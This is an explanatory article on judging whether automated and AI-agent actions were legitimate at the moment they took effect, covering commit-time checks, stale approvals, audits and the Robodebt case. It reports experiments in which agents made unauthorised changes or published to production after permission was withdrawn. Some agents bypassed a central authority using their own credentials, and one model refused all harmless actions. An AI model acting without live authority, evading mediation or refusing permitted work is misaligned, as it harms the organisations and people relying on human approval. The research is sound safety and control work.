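# Judging automated actions after the fact: was the action legitimate when it was committed?

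## What is being asked when an automated action is reviewed after the fact?

Retrospective review examines a decision or action after it has taken effect. Courts, ombudsmen, auditors and accident investigators have long reviewed the acts of officials and employees in this way, and they now review the acts of software too. An automated decision is one that software produces, with or without a person's later approval, and that changes someone's position or some system's state, such as refusing a benefit or suspending a licence. The Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises officials on drafting federal legislation, defines the term more broadly to include systems that only recommend a decision, summarise a file or match data for the person who decides. The broader definition makes sense because a person who accepts every recommendation may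 not be deciding anything in practice.

Some of this software now consists of AI agents, which are language models with access to tools that let them act as well as write text. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that such agents already delete files, send messages and issue payments. An action's effect is the lasting change it makes outside the system that proposed it. An email has an effect in this sense once it reaches the recipient's inbox, but not while it is a draft in the agent's working memory.

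### One refund, four questions

In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses an AI agent to pay refunds, and a customer has returned a machine that cost 4,000 euros. Under the retailer's rules, a manager may approve refunds of up to 5,000 euros if the warehouse has booked the goods in and a second employee has looked at the file.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The manager approves a refund of 4,000 euros to the customer's account. |
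| 10:04 | The manager withdraws the approval. |
| 10:05 | The agent's payment goes out. |
| 10:30 | The retailer changes the refund rule and lowers the managers' limit to 3,000 euros. |

Some weeks later, an auditor picks this payment out of a sample. She could be asking any of four questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

She could be asking what happened. The action is reconstructable if the surviving evidence lets her establish what the agent did, in what order and on what inputs, and here it does, down to the minute. But a list of events doesn't settle whether the payment was permissible at 10:05. That depends on what effect the approval, its withdrawal and the rule had at that time.

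Whether the payment was a good decision is a separate question. If the retailer did owe the customer the money, and the manager withdrew her approval only because she had confused two files, the payment was right on the merits but unauthorised. A manager can also approve a foolish refund while acting entirely within her powers. Australian law allows for this difference. Miller, writing from the office of the Ombudsman of New South Wales, notes in *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?* that the Ombudsman can investigate conduct that accords with a law or an established practice if the law or practice is itself unreasonable or unjust. But the two questions can overlap. Miller also counts reasonableness among the requirements of administrative law, so a public body's decision can be bad enough to be unlawful. The reviewer then has to treat reasonableness as part of what the rule required.

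The remaining question is who is responsible for the payment. For Australian federal decisions, the legislature is supposed to settle this in advance. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, a provision that authorises automated decision making must name, by position or title, someone with ultimate responsibility, usually the minister or the head of the agency. The provision typically treats the system's decision as that person's own. The retailer has no such provision. Its manager withdrew the approval in time, so responsibility probably lies with whoever let the agent pay without rechecking the approval.

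### Five tests at the moment of commit

The answer to the second question depends on which moment is chosen. The commit is the last moment at which the system could still withhold the effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) puts the check at the component that makes the change durable, which in the example is the payment service. The agent may have composed its request at 10:01, when the approval still stood, but that does not make the payment legitimate. If the payment service had kept outgoing transfers in a queue until 10:10, with a working cancel button, the commit would have fallen at 10:10.

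An action is legitimate when it is committed if it passes five tests at that moment: authority, a valid rule in force, the required facts, the required procedure, and a match between the act authorised and the act done. Failing any one test makes it illegitimate.

An action has authority only if a grant for it is in force when the action is committed. A grant is a recorded permission for a stated action from someone entitled to give it, and it can expire or its giver can withdraw it. The refund had no authority because its only grant ended at 10:04, which an agent that read the approval at 10:00 and never checked again would have missed. If another manager had separately approved the same refund and not withdrawn her approval, the payment would have had authority, because, as Santos-Grueiro argues, one complete and current justification is enough even when another has lapsed. For public bodies,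 the reviewer must find both the person or legal entity that held the power and the authority for letting software exercise it, because Parliament, in Miller's phrase, gives a power to a someone and never to a something. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel requires express legislative authority wherever the system itself makes the decision under legislation.

The rule must have been valid and in force at 10:05. A policy version is the exact text or code of a rule at a given time. The version that applies here has a 5,000-euro limit, so the refund passes this test. An auditor who read the rule a week later would see a 3,000-euro limit and fault the payment for the wrong reason. A later change could not excuse the payment either. If the retailer had dropped the approval requirement at 10:30, the payment at 10:05 would still have needed approval.

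In government, a rule can be in force inside an agency and still be invalid. The Australian Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains that policy that conflicts with legislation takes an agency outside its legal authority. Current law may also require an agency to apply an earlier rule, as with a backdated claim, so the same guide says systems should be able to run earlier versions of their rules. Systems can also keep running old code after the law has changed. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on automatic cancellations of income support that took no account of the job seeker's circumstances. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025) introduces this case under a heading about a law that changes while the system stays the same.

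The required facts are only those that the rule makes a condition. The warehouse had booked the machine in that morning, so the refund passes. But the result can depend on how the rule is worded. Suppose the warehouse opens the box a day later and finds bricks. If the rule requires a warehouse booking, the payment still passes because the condition held at 10:05. If the rule requires that the customer has actually returned the goods, the condition never held, even though nobody involved could have known.

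Procedure covers the steps that the rule requires before the action takes effect. The second employee confirmed the file at 10:02, so the refund passes this test too. The auditor may want to check how long the employee had the file open. Miller describes Australian immigration cases in which the decision came so soon after the decision-maker received the papers that the court found there had not been enough time even to read them. The court overturned the decisions because nobody had really considered the matter. Those cases concerned discretionary powers under statute, and a retailer's internal check carries no such legal weight, but the same reasoning applies. A ticked box is evidence that a step was taken, and sometimes weak evidence. In public decisions, the required procedure will often also include holding a fair hearing and giving reasons.

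The match test compares what the grant covered with what the agent did. The refund passes because the grant covered 4,000 euros to a named account, and the agent sent that amount to that account. It would have failed, even under a live approval, if the agent had sent 4,400 euros or used another account of the same customer. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a request to change ticket 99 when the only approval is for ticket 42. The change is unauthorised even though all the evidence is authentic and current.

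So the refund fails only the authority test, and at 10:03 the same payment would have passed all five tests. With so little time between the manager's withdrawal and the payment, the verdict depends on the accuracy of the clocks. If the approval service's clock ran two minutes slow, the manager actually withdrew approval at 10:06, after the payment. If an auditor cannot tell whether the clock was slow, the records fit both a legitimate and an illegitimate payment, and the proper verdict is undecidable. Nian and colleagues likewise allow a third outcome, besides compliance and violation, when the record lacks a field that the rule depends on.

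Lawyers and engineers came to most of these requirements separately. Miller groups the demands of administrative law under proper authorisation, appropriate procedures, appropriate assessment and adequate documentation. The Welsh Government's *Making good decisions* (2021) lists similar questions for public decision-makers: whether the decision is within their power, whether the right person is making it, whether they have considered everything relevant and nothing else, and whether a particular procedure applies. Santos-Grueiro, writing about software, requires a live grant, current facts, completed prior steps, an exact match with the effect and a path of execution that nobody has cancelled. The test of a valid rule comes from the law, because engineers take the governing policy as given, while lawyers also ask whether whoever wrote it had the power to do so. Documentation is not one of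 the five tests, because a missing record does not change whether the payment was authorised at 10:05. The missing record may breach a separate duty, and it may leave the reviewer unable to find out whether the payment was authorised.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Accountability means being answerable for what one has done. A system is auditable if it leaves evidence that someone can check, and auditing is checking that evidence. Nian and colleagues treat accountability as the goal, auditability as a property of the system and auditing as the process, and they claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

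How far that claim holds depends on how accountability is defined. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens) describes it as a social relation in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. On this view, publishing information does not amount to accountability because no forum has to examine it, so the retailer could keep flawless logs of every approval and payment without being accountable to anyone.

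By Bovens's definition, a person can also be accountable with almost no auditability. Suppose the retailer's audit committee summons the head of payments, who has no logs. He must explain himself and face hard questions, and he may lose his job because the logs are missing. Nian and colleagues instead use "accountability" to mean an auditor's ability to determine whether the system complied and who was responsible, and their claim is sound in that sense. Without evidence, a forum can still punish someone, but it cannot establish what it is punishing them for. A worthwhile review needs both someone with the standing to demand an answer and evidence to test that answer against.

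Neither half makes the payment agent accountable. Bovens's actors are individuals and organisations. The agent can produce an explanation on request, but a fine or dismissal means nothing to it, and the consequences fall on the retailer and its staff.

### The larger sense of legitimacy

In political philosophy, "legitimate" usually means something broader than the five tests. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, ask why the people who control automated decision systems are entitled to decide about others. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they divide questions about power into who exercises it, how, and for what ends, and they treat legitimacy as a question of who exercises it. For example, a successful investor would make better choices for a friend who handles money badly, but that does not give the investor the right to make them. Similarly,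 the accuracy, fairness and efficiency of software describe how someone uses a power, and do not show that they are entitled to it. Public acceptance does not show this either, since people regarded Enron and Volkswagen as upstanding companies until the misconduct came out.

Stone and Mittelstadt then examine what could justify the entitlement. Consent works badly where people do not know that a system is deciding about them or have no alternative. Public reason, the idea that power needs a justification no reasonable citizen would reject, suits constitutional basics but cannot settle details such as how many wrongful detentions to accept for a given gain in safety. They are most hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which legislatures and regulators set the limits and experts make the technical choices within them. They concede, though, that real democracies fall short of the equal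 influence this argument depends on.

Judging legitimacy at commit means taking the distribution of power as given and checking whether one act stayed within it. An act can fail this test even when the underlying power is legitimate. Hardly anyone would dispute that a retailer may decide on refunds and use software to do so, but the payment at 10:05 still lacked authority. An act can also pass the test while someone involved holds power that was never legitimated. A court may use a risk-scoring tool exactly as the rules provide, while the firm that designed the tool gains an influence over pretrial detention that no one legitimated. Stone and Mittelstadt make this complaint about Northpointe and its COMPAS algorithm. They do not think that every automated system needs fresh legitimation, since an employer who already has the lawful power to hire may simply be using it. They ask for fresh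 legitimation where the parties or the power changes.

This kind of review overlaps with Stone and Mittelstadt's account of legitimacy at only one point, since both treat an act outside the limits of a grant of power (*ultra vires*, or "beyond the powers") as illegitimate. Their warning about the fairness literature also applies to reviews. They argue that discussing how fairly someone decides, without asking why they get to decide, tacitly endorses their power. A company can likewise use a clean result on the five tests to suggest that its power is legitimate, but the result supports only the conclusion that this act was within the rules when it was committed.

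### Why anyone asks afterwards

Stopping the payment at 10:05 would have been better than arguing about it in November. Santos-Grueiro proposes a check that does this, but says its guarantee does not cover facts that the policy omits, effects that bypass the protected component, or trusted components that an attacker has compromised. Safeguards of this kind make unauthorised effects rarer, but they do not establish whether a particular effect was authorised once it exists. Sometimes the dispute is about the system's refusal to act. A better barrier against unauthorised payments does not help a person whose benefit claim the software has turned down, because that person needs someone to examine the refusal.

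Institutions that review actions do so after the fact by their nature. An appeal requires a decision, a lawsuit over harm usually follows the harm, an incident inquiry follows an incident, and auditors mostly sample completed transactions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman expects agencies to let people dispute automated decisions through internal review, a complaint to the Ombudsman, or a tribunal or court. Bovens calls accountability retrospective but adds that it also serves prevention, presumably because people take more care when they expect to explain themselves later.

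With software, the review can come long after the action. Miller observes that an automated error may not be obvious to the person it affects, and that no Australian jurisdiction imposed a general duty on agencies to report their use of such tools or notify people of it. By the time somebody asks, the rule may have gone through several versions and the manager may have left. She may also have changed her mind at 11:00 and approved the refund. Approval after an act by someone who could have authorised it beforehand is ratification. It may repair other things, but it does not mean that a grant was in force at 10:05.

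## What must hold at the moment an AI agent's action takes effect?

The refund agent read the manager's approval at 10:00, prepared the payment and sent it at 10:05, but the manager had changed her mind by then. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, in which a program checks a condition, does other work, and then acts as if the condition still held. Agents lengthen the gap because they plan, call tools and wait for people between the check and the act. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) describes agents that work for seconds or hours from a snapshot of rules and facts that may change before the agents finish.

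An approval can stop being valid before the action takes effect, even if nobody withdraws it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer's agent that may approve payouts below 5,000 dollars without senior review. The agent approves a claim at 4,800 dollars, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to 7,200 dollars. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the claim now needs a senior reviewer. The agent's limits can also shrink. In a trading example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), new evidence narrows the agent's trading limit while an approved order waits in a queue, although nobody has edited the policy.

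Suppose a third estimate brings the insurance loss back to 4,800 dollars. A simple comparison with the threshold would allow the payment. The controller that Bhadane and colleagues propose would not reuse the old approval, because the change is still in its log, and would decide the claim again. Which behaviour is right depends on whether the approval covered any payment below the limit or only a payment based on the file as it then stood. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the controller identified 15 stale approvals, held back 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed not to recheck approvals, so the replay mainly shows that the controller follows its own rules.

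### One complete justification for the exact change

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which requires the service that applies a change to find, at the moment of applying it, at least one complete and current justification for exactly that change. What the agent read earlier does not count. Each justification contains five kinds of evidence. In his running example, an agent tries to change the status of ticket 42 and relies on approval 3.

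| Evidence | What must be true at commit | For ticket 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to do so has permitted this exact change, and the permission is still live | Approval 3 permits the status change |
| Premise | The facts behind the permission still hold | The ticket is still at version 7, as it was when the approver gave approval 3 |
| Dependency | The steps that had to come first are complete | The approval is final |
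| Binding | The request equals the permitted change | Identifier, target, operation and content fingerprint all agree |
| Eligibility | The path of execution is still open | No extra condition here; elsewhere, that nobody has cancelled this branch of the work |

Grant and eligibility together correspond to the authority test for the refund. Premise corresponds to required facts, dependency to procedure, and binding to match. The table includes no test of whether the rule itself is lawful.

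Different systems usually hold these pieces. An approval service keeps the grants, the ticket service keeps the version numbers, and an orchestrator, the program that coordinates several agents, keeps the list of branches still open. Each of them signs a claim, and the claim names the justification it belongs to. To state the rule exactly, let σ be the true state of all these systems at commit and c the exact change, so that x = (σ, c). A candidate justification J consists of a grant g, premises P, dependencies O, a binding b and an eligibility condition e. Then:

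Valid(x, J) ≡ Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

CTA(x, C) ≡ ∃ J ∈ C : Valid(x, J)

The symbol ∧ means "and". Shape requires each piece of evidence that the policy lists to appear exactly once. Trusted requires each claim to come from an issuer entitled to make it. Coherent requires all the claims to name the same justification. The other five conditions are the rows of the table, and the service tests them against the real state, σ, not the agent's copy of it. The second line defines commit-time authorization (CTA), which requires at least one of the candidates C that accompany the request to be valid.

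At least one justification must pass every test by itself. Several justifications that each pass only some of the tests are not enough, even if together they cover all of them. One that passes every test is sufficient even if others fail, as would have been the case if a second manager had approved the refund.

The check and the write must also be atomic, meaning they form a single indivisible operation. Otherwise, checking the approval a second time only shortens the gap before the write, and someone can still withdraw the approval during that gap.

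### Three failures on one ticket

Web services often protect a write with a condition such as "apply this only if the ticket is still at version 7". Suppose the approver withdraws approval 3 while ticket 42 stays at version 7. The condition still holds, so the service applies the change without a live grant. The refund at 10:05 is the same kind of case. The amount, the account and the warehouse booking had not changed, so a check of those facts would have passed.

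In the second failure, a request to change ticket 99 relies on an approval for ticket 42. Rereading the approval would not help, and the failure can occur even if no time passes between check and use, so it is not a race between the two.

In the third failure, which is harder to see, the approver gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8. The approver gives approval 4 for the new version and later withdraws it, but never withdraws approval 3.

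| | Is the grant live? | Does the premise match version 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |
| Grant from 3 with premise from 4 | Yes | Yes |

A checker that looks separately for a live grant and a current premise will find both and apply the change, even though no live approval covers the ticket as it now stands. Every document in the file is genuine, so the fault would be easy to miss in a later review too. The Coherent condition catches it because the two claims refer to different justifications. Santos-Grueiro found this combined approval only in cases he constructed himself, so its frequency in practice is unknown.

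### Do approvals cover what agents do?

The other two failures do occur in deployed products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. He set the rules for inclusion before reading them. Each advisory had to name a version that fixed the fault, an approval or similar permission, and a lasting effect outside the scope of that permission. He excluded forged approvals and actions that had no approval.

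In 12 of the 17 cases, the product did something the approval did not cover, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. Cursor showed the user a command but hid its arguments. OpenClaw applied an approval for a run on one machine to a run on another. Claude Code had approval for a fixed version of a plugin but fetched the newest version from a branch of the same name. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something changed. For instance, somebody rewrote an approved script, or an operator tightened the policy while an approved action waited in a queue.

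Vendors classed four of those five, and none of the 12, as time-of-check to time-of-use faults. An auditor who only compared the time of the approval with the time of the act would therefore pass most of these cases. The sample cannot be used to estimate a rate, because 13 of the advisories concern OpenClaw and the sorting into categories is Santos-Grueiro's own.

Measures of task success do not show the difference either. The benchmark τ-bench simulates customer service conversations and scores an agent by comparing the shop's database with the correct final state. Santos-Grueiro took three of its retail tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and added a permission for the customer's account that its owner could withdraw. He ran them with five models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the owner withdrew permission immediately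 before the first change to the database, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made an unauthorised change in all three runs, and Qwen, which rarely finished a task, made one. The official scorer gave full credit to every run with an unauthorised change.

The agents could hardly have known that permission had been withdrawn, since this happened after they last checked. When a status query did reveal the withdrawal, every model that received the notice did not act. The mistake is to treat a success score as evidence of permission. An auditor would make the same mistake by inferring from a correct balance that someone approved the payment.

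### What agents do when an approval lapses

Agents might close the gap themselves by checking at the right moment. To test this, Santos-Grueiro built 18 tasks in which an agent reads, prepares and then makes a lasting change on a local service. The agent's instructions permit the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still hold. Partway through, the owner withdraws the approval, changes a fact it depended on, or closes the branch of work. In the silent condition, the agent receives no signal. In the notice condition, it receives a factual message with the result of its preparation. In the status condition, it has a tool it can use to ask about the current status. A separate program used only the owners' and services' logs to label each change as authorised or not.

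Each model had 36 runs per condition on services without a commit-time check. The table counts the runs in which the model completed the task with an unauthorised change.

| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Fable | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Sonnet | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

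Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's interface blocked many of its requests as possible cyber misuse. These refusals clustered in certain tasks, so Fable's figures come from a non-random subset of runs.

The silent column looks worse for the models than it is, because the agent could not find out about a withdrawn grant or a closed branch, so finishing the task was bound to be unauthorised. But in 14 of the 36 runs, the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary reading tools. GPT still completed 8 of those 14 without authority, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered.

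Notices worked well for the three stronger models. Qwen failed 15 times with notices, 12 of them because it sent the final change together with the preparation, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped only when an agent used it. GPT used it after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

A model that avoids committing invalid actions can also abort harmless ones. In another study, the models had to choose between committing and aborting, with an explicit flag whenever a required fact had become invalid. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 flagged actions. GPT committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 harmless controls, citing the need for a further check, which the set-up did not allow. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the name of the response for going ahead, "safe_commit", may have influenced some of these choices.

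Even an agent that always asks whether it is authorized can lose that authority just after it gets the answer, so the service must make the final check.

### Checking at the service

Santos-Grueiro built CommitGate, a component that selects a complete justification, which the service then validates in the same operation as the write. He compared four set-ups on three small systems, with 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised changes each. With no check, all 12 unauthorised changes went through. When the resource was checked again just before the write, nine went through, including every case in which the authority lapsed after that check. With an atomic check, none did, and all the authorised changes still succeeded. A service that performed the full check itself was as safe as one with CommitGate in front of it, so the protection comes from the rule and the atomic operation rather than from CommitGate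 itself.

The LangChain experiment tested the check on a library that developers already use to build agents. LangChain can pause an agent until a person approves a pending call. It shows the ticket's state when the model requests the change, accepts the approval later, and executes without looking at the ticket again. Santos-Grueiro scripted changes by the approver and the ticket's owner during that pause. In 23 runs across the five models, LangChain's normal path applied 28 changes, all unauthorised. The models could not prevent this because they had no turn between the scripted changes and the execution. In matching runs with the check added, it refused all 28. The four larger models read the ticket again after each refusal, then made 19 authorised changes and no unauthorised ones.

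These tests check whether a mechanism enforces its stated policy, and a mechanism enforcing a wrong policy would pass them too. In one case, the outcome depends heavily on how the policy is worded. An agent sends two changes to the same ticket in one message, with approval for both at version 7. The first change moves the ticket to version 8, so the second is based on an outdated version. LangChain's normal path applied the second change for all five models, and the protected path refused it for all five. Whether that change was unauthorised depends on what the approver intended. Someone who approved both might be surprised that the first had invalidated the second. The policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so even an edit to a field the agent had never read led to refusals.

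CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to admit a change than simpler software enforcing the same policy, and on average it added less than one millisecond to a complete operation of 47 to 57 milliseconds. Contention had a larger effect. When 16 workers tried to change the same target at once, one succeeded and the other 15 had to give up because the first write made their version numbers obsolete.

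An agent can sometimes still finish its task after an action is refused. In a set of software repairs, the owner withdrew permission to publish to production, and the instructions named a separately approved staging area as the fallback. When nothing checked whether the permission still held, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production without permission in all 12 runs, and the code passed its tests each time. With the check, they never published to production. When the owner withdrew permission without notice, they published to staging in 11 of the 12 runs with the check and stopped in the other.

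### What the guarantee leaves out

The scheme's guarantee excludes omitted facts, bypassed services and compromised components. It also does not cover disclosure. If an agent sends a customer's file to an outside tool while preparing a change, refusing the change later does not reverse the disclosure. The scheme also does not guarantee that an authorised task will finish, since a slow approval service or a burst of competing requests can block it.

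A more difficult exception arises when the approval and the resource belong to separate services. The ticket service can lock its own records while it writes, but it cannot lock an approval held by another service. Santos-Grueiro therefore has the approval service issue a reservation, which permits the exact change once and expires after a short time τ. If the owner withdraws the original approval after the reservation is issued, the ticket service will still accept the reservation until it expires. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 with expiry at tick 12, the owner withdrew the approval at tick 11, and the ticket service accepted the change at tick 12. A reservation can be used at most τ + 2ε after it is issued, where ε is the largest error of either clock.

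If the refund system had used ten-second reservations, a payment at five seconds past 10:04 could have gone out on a reservation made just before the manager withdrew approval. Whether that payment was authorised depends on whether the retailer's rules let a reservation outlast the approval behind it. A cheque cashed before the drawer stops it raises a similar question, but people who sign cheques generally know about that risk, while a manager who presses "withdraw" may not know that payments can still go out for up to ten seconds.

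Santos-Grueiro has proved the central claims in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proofs cover a model of the system in which issuers are honest and every write goes through the check, and they do not establish that the actual code matches the model. He also reports a contrary result from the paper on BSC-R, a rival design, which found 44.5% invalid commits when a reimplementation of his scheme was tested on a third team's set of attacks. He replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and a different service, and that the attacks included properties his scheme does not claim to protect. His reply is fair but limited, and it also implies that a system can be labeled "commit-time authorization" and protect much less than the original.

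### Reject and rerun

Commit-time authorization covers the facts that the permission depends on, but an agent may have relied on much else. Salas takes a broader approach, treating everything an agent produces as a proposal that has no force until a central authority admits it.

The proposal lists the task, the snapshot of rules and facts from which the agent worked, the dependencies that govern the task, the evidence and the requested action. It also lists the versions of the model, prompts, tools and verification software involved. On arrival, the authority takes these steps:

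1. It authenticates the sender and confirms that the sender may submit work for this task.
2. It looks up the current version of every declared dependency.
3. It compares the model, prompts, tools and verifier with those now required.
4. If a change affects the task, it rejects the proposal as stale, and the agent must load the current state and start again.
5. If nothing relevant has changed, it runs the current verifier on the proposal and its evidence.
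6. If the verifier passes, the authority records its verdict, reserves an identity for the effect and places a command in an outbox, all in one transaction. A relay then sends the command.

Salas took the pattern from databases, where optimistic concurrency control lets transactions run side by side and reruns those that fail because of a conflict. He adds his own definition of a conflict. If the company replaces its model halfway through a task that requires the current one, the agent's work is stale even if every approval is still valid. A change elsewhere in the organisation does not make the work stale. In three runs of a scripted supplier check, a new tax standard meant the agent had to redo the tax step but not its finished work on the supplier's legal identity.

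Salas holds that once the authority has recorded its verdict and the outbox command, a later rule change does not make the admitted decision stale, and cancelling it takes a new decision. Suppose the retailer used this system, and the authority admitted the refund at 10:03, the manager withdrew her approval at 10:04 and the relay sent the money at 10:05. On Salas's account, the payment is legitimate. But the money was still in the outbox at 10:04. If the relay could have held it back then, the commit had not yet happened, and the manager withdrew her approval before it did. An organisation can settle the matter in advance by making admission final and telling its managers so. If it hasn't, a reviewer will have to decide what the manager's withdrawal was supposed to achieve. Shortening the delay between admission and sending reduces the number of such cases, and Salas says a production system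 must limit and monitor that delay.

His main experiment ran the authority, the relay and an outside service as separate programs on one computer, using proposals that a model had produced earlier. In two of the three arms, an agent also had its own credentials and could use them to reach the outside service directly.

| Arm | Effects in the authority's outbox | Effects at the outside service | Direct effects | Direct effects detected |
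|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bypass | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypass, no comparison of journals | 18 | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| Bypass, with comparison of journals | 18 | 26 | 8 | 8 |

The protocol worked as intended for tasks that went through the authority. Eight tasks whose model had lost its approval went to the fallback model and took effect once each, and eight unaffected tasks kept their original model. But in both bypass arms, an auditor who reconstructed the authority's entire ledger would have found no trace of the eight direct effects. They were detected only by comparing the ledger with an independent record, the outside service's journal, 60 to 130 milliseconds after they occurred. The comparison neither prevented nor reversed them, and it worked because Salas had made the journal complete. The tests are small and he wrote the cases himself, but effects that bypass the authority would be missing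 from its ledger at any scale.

### Requiring the agent's inputs to hold still

*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) goes further than Salas by starting from everything the agent saw. It extends serializability, a long-standing database guarantee that transactions running at the same time leave the same result as if they had run one after another in some order. A database can guarantee this for its own tables, but it does not detect changes made elsewhere, such as to a supplier's certificate or a spending policy. The paper's extension, strict cognitive serializability, requires a single logical moment at which every value shown to the agent is the same as when the agent saw it, with locks or reservations that hold until the agent's change is durable.

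This is a different test from commit-time authorization. An agent may have a valid approval to order 60 machines but have chosen that number from stock figures that are now wrong. Santos-Grueiro's check allows the order unless the policy makes the stock figures a premise. He and Yu's strict profile refuses it, but also refuses orders that are still sensible, because a change to any recorded input blocks the order. They therefore add a compatible profile, which allows inputs to have changed and tests the proposed order against all the current values together.

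The conditions must be tested together, because two changes can each be acceptable alone but not in combination. Suppose the spending limit is 100, existing commitments are 20 and the agent proposes an order of 60. If commitments rise to 35, the total is 95 and the order still fits. If instead the limit falls to 80, the total is 80 and the order just fits. If both happen, the total of 95 exceeds the limit of 80. The combined approval for ticket 42 had the same defect, since each part passed when tested alone.

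In He and Yu's benchmark, with a fifth of the transactions subject to outside changes, the strict profile committed 80.1% of proposals and the compatible profile 92.8%. The mean extra delay at commit was 3.22 milliseconds. They also ran 28 scripted histories 100 times each and report that neither profile admitted an invalid change, but their own figures for one history contradict this. In that history the order is for 60, commitments rise to 45 and the limit falls to 80, so admitting the order would bring the total to 105. He and Yu use these numbers as an example of an order that must fail when they explain the joint test, but their results list the same order as correctly admitted in every run, on the ground that 60 + 45 is at most 80. The error may be a slip in the write-up or a fault in the test itself, so the claim of no invalid admissions under the compatible profile is unreliable until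 they correct it.

Their theoretical limit is sound and more useful. If two histories give the gate exactly the same information but the change is valid in only one, a gate that ever commits in the valid case will also commit in the invalid one. The gate must refuse both to avoid error. A later reviewer with the same information can't distinguish the two cases either, and has to return the verdict "undecidable". That verdict leaves the committed change in place, whereas a refusal by the gate would have prevented it.

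### What availability and complete mediation cost

All these designs block an action when they cannot determine whether to allow it. If the authority is unreachable, Salas requires agents to keep their work and wait, and forbids them to act on a cached copy of the rules. Salas regards this as an ordinary business continuity problem, which companies already handle with spare servers and failover, and prefers a visible outage to actions that silently follow different rules. Any decision that the authority has acknowledged must survive a crash, because losing one would make its ledger worthless. He and Yu accept a similar loss of availability on a smaller scale. If a reply goes missing and nobody can prove that the change failed, their reservation stays in place indefinitely and blocks others.

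Santos-Grueiro classes a withheld effect as a "safe non-completion", which is accurate from the service's side. But a day's delay at the gate can cause someone waiting for a benefit payment to miss their rent. An organisation that adopts such a gate has to decide which delays it can impose on people, because the protocol does not cover that decision.

The alternative is to let local gateways admit effects on their own for a while. Salas tested this with three gateways. In the healthy runs, they committed 60 effects, none of them stale. When he set one gateway's clock outside its permitted error, a gateway that relied on time alone committed an effect about 26 milliseconds too early. When most of the coordinating servers failed, the gateways admitted nothing improper but took 545 milliseconds to recover, exceeding the 500-millisecond limit he had set beforehand. Local admission improves availability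 but makes legitimacy depend on clocks and on how long each cached permission lasts.

Complete mediation, the more demanding condition, means every path to an effect passes through the check. An agent must not hold its own credentials for the bank or the code repository. The organisation has to control outgoing connections and put an adapter in front of every tool. Under He and Yu's scheme, every other program that writes to the same records must also take the same locks, and even one old script that fails to do so will break the guarantee. Bhadane and colleagues list direct database edits, separate payment channels and manual overrides among the routes their controller cannot monitor.

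Reading data can also need mediation. Salas counts sending protected data across a trust boundary as an effect, even when the agent is only looking something up, because nobody can take the data back afterwards. If a retailer's agent runs on an outside company's model, sending the customer's file to that model therefore already needs authority, minutes before any refund.

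## Can a decision be perfectly reproducible and still illegitimate?

A check at the moment of commit enforces a policy even if it is unlawful, and the log then shows that every action followed the policy. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts between July 2015 and November 2019, had a fault of this kind. Anyone with the tax data and the formula could recompute a debt, but the formula was never lawful.

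### Surviving evidence and facts at commit

An action's legitimacy depends on what was true when it was committed, and losing a record later does not change what was true then. Whether the action can be reconstructed depends on what evidence survives. An action can therefore be legitimate or illegitimate whether or not it can be reconstructed.

| | Legitimate at commit | Illegitimate at commit |
|---|---|---|
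| Reconstructable | The refund goes out at 10:03, while the approval stands, and every log survives. | A Robodebt demand rests on data and a formula that survive, but the law does not allow the formula. |
| Not reconstructable | A student receives the correct benefit in 2012 and later loses her payslips, and no other record of her fortnightly pay survives. | The refund goes out at 10:05, after the manager's withdrawal, and the retailer then loses the approval log. |

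Without the approval log, the payment at 10:05 looks the same as an authorised one, so neither could be judged legitimate or illegitimate. Missing evidence does not always prevent a verdict, though, because one failed test is enough to fault an action. For example, the Robodebt demand could be shown to be invalid without finding out what each recipient earned in each fortnight.

### How averaging produced a debt

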